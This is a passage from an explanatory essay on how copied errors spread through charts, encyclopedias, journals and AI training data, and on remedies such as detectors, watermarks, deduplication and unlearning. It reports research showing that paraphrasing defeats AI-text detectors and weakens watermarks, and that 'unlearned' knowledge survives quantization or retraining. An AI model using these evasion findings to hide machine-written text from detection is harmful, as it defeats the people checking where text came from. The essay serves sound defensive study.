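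The controlled experiments are better evidence. In both, AI-written pages made up a larger share of the results than of the pages being searched. Dai and colleagues had already reported in 2024 that neural retrievers, which compare texts by meaning instead of by shared words, are biased towards text from language models. But in Yu's final mixture, BM25, which is not a language model, favoured the AI-written pages about as much as GPT-5-nano did. That points to ordinary causes, such as well-chosen keywords and a close match to the question. A search company could therefore remove any bias its language models have towards AI writing and still return mostly AI-written pages.

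### Encyclopedias written by machines

Chatbots often cite encyclopedias, some of which are now written by language models. In October 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia with about 885,000 articles written by its language model, Grok. Readers can suggest corrections but can't edit the articles directly. Many of the first articles carried a notice that xAI had adapted them from Wikipedia.

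Soon after the site's launch, Harold Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech compared nearly all of it with Wikipedia. They found that much of the site was highly derivative of Wikipedia, including articles without the notice. The site also cited many more sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable, with dozens of citations to sites such as Infowars, which promotes conspiracy theories, and Stormfront, a neo-Nazi forum.

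When a Grokipedia article repeats a statement from Wikipedia, the two count as one source, unless Grok checked the statement against another source. A chatbot that retrieves both may present them as two separate sources. A reader could recognise a word-for-word copy, but Grok often rewrites and expands what it copies, much as nineteenth-century writers added snow and granite to their descriptions of the Mountains of Kong.

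Chatbots began to cite Grokipedia within months of its launch. In January 2026 Ahrefs told The Verge that, across 13.6 million test prompts, ChatGPT had cited Grokipedia in about 263,000 answers (2%) and English Wikipedia in about 2.9 million (21%). The risk of repeating errors is probably greatest on obscure subjects, where a search tool has few other pages to draw on.

Small-language editions of Wikipedia have a related problem, which Jacob Judah described in MIT Technology Review in 2025. Kenneth Wehr, who looked after the Greenlandic edition, found that people who didn't speak Greenlandic had written almost all of its roughly 1,500 articles, many of them with machine translation. One article gave Canada a population of 41. The sentences themselves were often wrong, unlike those in Lsjbot's articles, and there were few Greenlandic readers to correct them.

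Translation programs learn from whatever text exists in a language, and for many small languages Wikipedia is one of the largest collections online. If bad translations fill an edition, later programs learn from them, and volunteers may use those programs to write more articles. Wehr asked for the Greenlandic edition to be closed, and Wikipedia's language committee agreed in 2025, partly because AI tools had produced so much nonsense that it could misrepresent the language.

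## How are copied errors removed, and what keeps new ones out?

Hydrographers, who make sea charts, often had reports of islands that they could neither confirm nor safely ignore, so they devised marks for them. These include "ED" (existence doubtful), "PD" (position doubtful), for islands that ships have reported in different places, and "PA" (position approximate), for islands whose position nobody has fixed accurately. ED is still in the Canadian Hydrographic Service's *Canadian Chart 1 Symbols, Abbreviations and Terms* and the International Hydrographic Organization's *International Abbreviations* (2018).

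The crew of a passing ship often couldn't tell which mark an island deserved. *Hydrographical Reports*, a collection of notes from naval ships, records that Commander Dupuis passed over the charted position of Hunter Island around noon on 26 July 1874, in clear weather, and saw no land, and that HMS *Conflict* passed the charted position of the Mortlock Islands without seeing them. Later charts dropped this Hunter Island, but the Mortlocks are real.

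Even a well-known island can stay in the wrong place on charts if nobody has a reason to check it. The Royal Navy's *Navy finds Pacific island has been in wrong place for 85 years* (2022) reports that the patrol ship HMS *Spey* found Henderson Island, in the Pitcairn group, a mile south of its charted position. Charts had shown the island in the wrong position since 1937.

### The deletions of 1875

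Sir Frederick Evans became Hydrographer of the Admiralty in 1874, according to Geographicus, and the next year he removed doubtful islands from the Pacific chart. Moore (2015), in *The Man Who Erased Islands From Our Maps*, reports that Evans removed 123 islands, three of which turned out to be real. Moore also credits Evans with creating the chart, number 2683, but GeoGarage's *Lost islands* (2012) dates its first issue to 1859, so Evans was revising an existing chart.

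*The World As It Never Was* (Brooke-Hitching, 2016) and *These fabled 'ghost' islands exist only in atlases* (O'Connell, 2022) also give the figure of 123, and the former adds that the islands were marked ED. O'Connell interviewed Brooke-Hitching and probably took the number from him, so the two aren't separate confirmations. The evidence for the three real islands is weaker. Moore was summarising a magazine article and doesn't name them, and the other two accounts don't mention them. All these figures may come from a book on lost islands by the oceanographer Henry Stommel (1984), which has a chapter on the 1875 revision.

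If the figures are right, Evans deleted 120 false islands and three real ones, so 2.4% of the deleted islands existed. Deleting the whole batch was justified only if omitting a real island did less than 40 times as much harm as showing a false one. A ratio of a thousand to one is plausible for a rock that could sink a ship, and at that ratio Evans should have left all 123 on the chart.

That calculation leaves out how the marks affected the people reading them. A captain who sees 123 islands marked as doubtful, when only three exist, learns to ignore the marks, so they no longer warn anyone about the three real islands. A wrong deletion is also easier to discover than a wrong inclusion, because any ship that sights the missing island can report it, although the first ship to find it may run aground.

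Evans also deleted too little. Moore notes that Morrell Island, north-west of Hawaii, stayed on various maps until the 1920s and on Lufthansa's globes as late as the 1980s. Los Buenos Jardines, a pair of islands described in 1529, lasted until the 1970s. No cut-off could have avoided both kinds of mistake, because the evidence for some real islands was as poor as for the phantoms. Antarctic cruises now stop at Bouvet Island, in the far South Atlantic, but a strict editor would have deleted it. A French navigator sighted it in 1739, and O'Connell writes that nobody saw it again for almost 80 years and that later crews logged it in different places under different names.

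### What a correction needs

To remove a copied error, someone has to check the claim against direct evidence, find the source that others copied, and have a way to correct every copy. Most failed corrections lacked at least one of these.

The check itself can go wrong. Jot101 recounts that in 1794 the Spanish survey ship *Atrevida* charted the three Aurora Islands, south-east of the Falklands, and fixed their position by the stars. The islands do not exist, but chartmakers then advertised a "new and correct delineation" of them. Modern instruments help, but in 1980 Stommel and his colleagues saw an island by eye and on radar and could not find it nine months later. GeoGarage also reports Stommel's warning that very small islands can be missed on satellite images without a careful search, which was slow and expensive.

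A check removes an error only if somebody acts on it. An American expedition found no trace of the Royal Company's Islands, south-west of Tasmania, in 1840, but the Admiralty did not remove them from its charts until 1904. The New Zealand Herald reported that the Admiralty used a Notice to Mariners to remove Dougherty Island. Navigators use these notices to correct charts they already own, even at sea, but atlas publishers had no such system.

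| | Check against the world | Upstream source | Route to every copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared data file | Often cheap, by comparing it with images or soundings | Traceable if each product lists its inputs | One repair fixes later downloads, but not copies already taken |
| Printed atlas | Needs a voyage or a survey | Seldom stated | None; owners keep the error until they buy a new edition |
| Journal article | Needs the raw data or a repeat of the study | The reference list names it | A notice attached to the article, which people who cite it may never see |
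| Trained model | Possible for one claim at a time | Lost, because training blends documents into the same parameters | Immediate for a hosted model, none for copies people have downloaded |

Sandy Island was easy to remove because scientists could trace the error to one file and most users took their coastlines from a few maintainers. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can distribute a correction even more easily, because it can replace the model for everybody at once. But it can't look up which document a model's false claim came from, or which other claims came from the same document.

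### How long people cite retracted papers

Journals have the most formal system for withdrawing a claim, but it works badly. In 2021 Hsiao and Schneider examined 13,252 passages in biomedical papers that cited an article after its retraction. Only 5.4% mentioned the retraction. Some researchers may have copied the reference from an older paper, where it carried no warning, and others may have saved the article before it was retracted.

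Wikipedia does better, but its corrections are slow. A study led by Haohan Shi of Northwestern University found 1,181 Wikipedia citations of retracted papers, according to Retraction Watch. Editors had added just over half of them before the retraction, and these took a median of 3.68 years to correct. About a fifth were added after the retraction with no warning to readers. Just over a quarter mentioned the retraction.

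Software can shorten the delay if it has a complete list of retractions. *Retracted articles cited in Wikipedia* (Willighagen, 2025) describes a Wikipedia citation template that flags retracted papers automatically, using Wikidata, the database that Wikipedia's editions share. But Wikidata listed about 22,000 retracted articles, while Retraction Watch's database had more than 60,000. Willighagen searched Wikipedia for the missing ones and found dozens of citations. One withdrawn review was cited in nine articles, mostly about autism, gluten and milk proteins. Not all of these citations are mistakes, because some are in articles about scientific fraud that cite a paper for its retraction, and publishers sometimes withdraw a medical review only because it is out of date.

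Chatbots and AI research tools have also cited retracted papers. MIT Technology Review reported in September 2025 that a medical researcher had asked ChatGPT questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. ChatGPT's answers cited retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in three. The magazine tried the same papers on tools made for scientists. Elicit cited five of them, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18, all without mentioning the retractions. Consensus then added retraction data to its search engine, and in a later test it cited only five. The company could do this without retraining a model, which is a strong argument for keeping facts that may change in a knowledge base, where someone can withdraw them.

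### Screening a training corpus

AI detectors are usually the first tool developers consider for keeping synthetic text out of a training corpus. They score each document separately, and rewording can defeat them. Krishna and colleagues showed in 2023 that paraphrasing AI text with another model cut one detector's success rate from 70.3% to 4.6%, at a fixed false-alarm rate of 1%. Detectors have improved since then, but so have the models that generate the text.

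Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, score whole collections instead, so that errors on single documents partly average out. Their program measures how varied the vocabulary is, how quickly the frequency of rare phrases falls off, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. (Models tend to agree more closely about machine-written text.) It then calculates how far the collection lies from human text of the same kind:

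*s* = √[(*f* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − *μ*)].

Here *f* is the list of three measurements, *μ* is their average in text known to be human, and Σ is how much they normally vary, both separately and together. Dividing by Σ keeps two correlated warning signs from counting twice, just as two atlases copied from the same chart should count as one source.

The results are modest so far. The combined score ranked 36 small collections by their share of synthetic text with a correlation of 0.930, but vocabulary alone reached 0.969. The synthetic text consisted of repetitive templates written by the researchers, which made the vocabulary measure look better than it would against a fluent chatbot. When the text came from real but very small models, the program distinguished it from human text with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.96, but each figure compares only 12 human documents with 12 generated ones. Myakala and colleagues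 have not yet compared the program with existing detectors.

The program raised many false alarms on contracts, clinical notes and encyclopedia entries, which are naturally repetitive. Its threshold was meant to flag 5% of human text, but it flagged 21% of each of these. Setting the threshold on a separate, larger sample of human text brought the rate to between 4% and 7% in every subject. A developer who skipped that step would discard a fifth of the human-written legal and medical text, including many of the rare facts that the filtering was supposed to protect.

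Myakala and colleagues also planted eight invented facts in a small corpus that was 70% synthetic, removed the most suspicious parts, and trained a model on the rest. The model learned nearly all of the facts even with no filtering, so the experiment couldn't show any benefit from filtering. When they removed 75% of the corpus, which was more than the synthetic share, they deleted too much, as Evans had, and only five or six of the eight facts remained.

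### Watermarks and records of origin

A watermark makes AI text easier to recognise by marking it as the model writes. In the best-known design, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, a program uses a secret key and the previous word to divide the vocabulary at random into "green" and "red" words. It then nudges the model towards green ones. The division changes at every word, so readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can count. If half the vocabulary is green, a person who writes *T* words will use about *T*/2 green ones, and the evidence for a watermark is

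*z* = (green words − *T*/2) / (√*T*/2).

A passage of 200 words with 140 green words has a *z* of 5.7. A person would produce that many by chance about once in 130 million passages, so this test is far more reliable than judging by style.

Paraphrasing weakens the mark, however. Whether a word is green depends on the word before it, so the mark survives only where both are unchanged. If someone replaces half the words at random, about a quarter of the pairs survive, and the expected number of green words falls from 140 to 110. Human writers reach 110 about 9% of the time. A longer document would still show the mark, since 1,100 green words in 2,000 gives a *z* of 4.5.

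The watermark is also weakest in the kind of text that reference sources contain. After "the capital of France is", there is only one good next word, so the program can't favour a green one without making the sentence false. Ordinary prose gives it more words to choose from. In 2024, Dathathri and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing a related method on nearly 20 million of Gemini's answers, and users rated watermarked and unwatermarked answers about equally. But a watermark covers only models whose developers use it, and anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can switch it off. A missing watermark is therefore almost no evidence that a person wrote the text.

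Records of origin instead document where good material came from. A publisher can attach a signed record to a file, stating who made it and with what tools, and software can detect any later change. This works better for photographs than for text, because copying and pasting a paragraph leaves the record behind. Training datasets are as poorly documented as old gazetteers. Longpre and colleagues audited more than 1,800 text datasets in 2023 and found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for over 70% of them. People who share a dataset without recording its licence are unlikely to have recorded which of its pages were copied from others.

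### Counting copies once

A language model learns from each copy of a claim as if it were a separate source, so deleting duplicates should reduce the damage from copying, no matter who wrote the text. In the earlier example of the village church, 20 copies of a wrong date outnumbered five correct pages. Keeping only one of those copies cuts the wrong date's share of the pages from 80% to 17%.

Developers already remove duplicate text from training data for other reasons. Lee and colleagues found in 2021 that one 61-word sentence appeared more than 60,000 times in a widely used training corpus, and that models trained after deduplication output memorised text about a tenth as often.

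Their method for near-duplicates cuts each document into short overlapping runs of words. The similarity *s* of two documents is the number of runs they share, divided by the number found in either. Comparing billions of documents pair by pair would take too long, so the program compares compact summaries, and notices a pair with a probability of

1 − (1 − *s*²⁰)⁴⁵⁰.

The chance of a match is 99.5% for a similarity of 0.8, 30% for 0.7, and 0.04% for 0.5. This steep drop avoids false matches, but it also lets lightly edited copies through. With runs of five words, changing seven well-spaced words in a 100-word paragraph lowers the similarity to about 0.47. The program can therefore miss a copied description of the Mountains of Kong if the writer has added details such as snow.

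Other programs compare documents by meaning, which catches reworded copies. They have a worse flaw for this purpose, because they also match reports by two captains who saw the same island independently, and deleting either report discards real evidence. To discount copies but keep independent witnesses, a developer would have to look for shared errors, as textual scholars do. No published training corpus seems to have been built that way.

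### Checking references before publication

Publishers can use software to check in seconds whether a reference exists. They already match reference lists against Crossref, a registry of DOIs, to add links. Yet they had left 98.4% of the papers in Topaz's audit uncorrected.

Rejecting papers automatically would still be a mistake. Zhao and colleagues matched 95.1% of references at their first attempt, so about two in a typical list of 40 would fail, nearly all of them real works with unusual formatting or no database entry. If the failures fell at random, 87% of such lists would have at least one. A person has to check the failures, and the easiest person to ask is the author, before anyone reviews the paper.

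The check must also compare titles, because models sometimes give an invented reference the DOI of a real article. Even then, a lookup does not show whether a real article supports the sentence that cites it. The citation of the bixonimania preprint in *Cureus* would have passed, because the preprint existed.

### Wikipedia's rules

Wikipedia's English edition has moved from tolerating AI-written articles to banning most of them. In August 2025 its editors agreed that administrators could delete a page without the usual week of discussion if it showed clear signs that nobody had reviewed a model's output, such as references to works that don't exist or sentences addressed to the person who typed the prompt. Later that year, editors adopted a guideline against generating articles from scratch with language models. In March 2026 they extended it to prohibit using models to write or rewrite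 article text, except to lightly copy-edit their own work or to produce translations they can check.

The 2025 deletion rule is easier to enforce because it depends on evidence anyone can verify, such as an invented reference, which is a fault whoever wrote it. The 2026 ban depends on knowing how someone produced a text. According to the guideline, some people naturally write like a language model, so style alone doesn't justify punishing an editor. The ban will probably stop careless newcomers more than people who remove the obvious signs of AI writing. There seems to be no published count of AI-written articles before and after the rules, so the rules' effect is unknown. They also apply only to the English edition. The small editions with the fewest editors, which machine-made articles have harmed most, set their own rules.

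### Errors a model has already learned

Once a model has learned a false claim, the sure way to remove it is to train a new model without it, but this is far too expensive to do for each error. Knowledge editing instead changes the existing model's parameters. In 2022, Meng and colleagues located the layers where a model seemed to store a fact such as the city of the Eiffel Tower. They treated one layer as a lookup table, in which the internal pattern for "Eiffel Tower" retrieves "Paris", and calculated a change that would make it retrieve "Rome" while affecting other entries as little as possible. The edited model also gave directions to the tower from places in Rome.

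However, when Cohen and colleagues tested about 5,000 edits in 2023, the models often failed to adjust related facts to match. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. If someone edited a model to answer that Sandy Island doesn't exist, the model might still include the island in a list of places near New Caledonia.

Unlearning is meant to remove information from a model without replacing it. A common method trains the model to give certain passages a lower probability, while continuing to train it on other text so that it keeps its general abilities. A model trained this way can pass a direct test and still retain the material. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024 that models treated with such methods kept 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to have lost. When the parameters were rounded to four bits, a routine way to save memory, the models had 83% of it. Unlearning had changed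 the parameters so little that many of them rounded to the same values as before.

Deeb and Roger (2024) tested the same thing in another way. They made a model unlearn a set of unrelated facts, retrained it on some of them, and asked it about the rest. It regained 88% of its original accuracy on those remaining facts. Because nobody could have guessed them from the retraining, the model must have still held them after it stopped stating them.

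One approach gets better results by training a copy of the model. Lee and colleagues (2025) made a model unlearn something, then partly scrambled the parameters of a copy and trained it to imitate the unlearned model's answers. Because those answers no longer contained the unwanted material, most of it did not carry over to the copy. At its strongest setting, the method was as robust as retraining from scratch on filtered data and took 60–80% of the computation, though the tests used narrow tasks, such as making a model unlearn Korean while keeping its English.

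Most of this research concerns private or dangerous information, where the goal is to stop it from being repeated. Correcting an error should be somewhat easier, because there is a true answer to teach in its place. But someone first has to know the error exists, and editing fixes one claim at a time.

### Does it matter who wrote the text?

The simplest way to avoid synthetic text is to use pages that archives saved before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Common Crawl has years of them, and using them requires no detector. They contain nothing about later events, and they include some machine-made text, since Lsjbot had written millions of articles by then. They are still very useful as a stock of human writing to keep mixing into new training data.

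The old web contains errors too, including the two bad scans behind "vegetative electron microscopy", Jolly Dump's hotels and the toaster of Alan MacMasters. The main objection to any filtering by author is that people wrote or copied every one of those errors, while many AI-written pages are accurate. In the search experiment by Yu and colleagues, the synthetic pages were right more often than the human pages they came from, so keeping only human text would have made that collection less accurate.

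The objection is right about accuracy, but a developer can also use authorship to judge whether pages are independent of one another. A thousand pages from one model share its mistakes and gaps, unlike pages by a thousand people who haven't copied one another, even if each person is less accurate. So the author matters most when a developer is deciding how much weight to give agreement between pages, or trying to preserve rare facts. A developer who wants to know whether a particular claim is true does better to ignore who wrote it and look for a check, such as a sounding, a photograph or a working program. Such checks take a lot of work, as they did for the *Nimrod*, and filtering by author is popular largely because it is easier.
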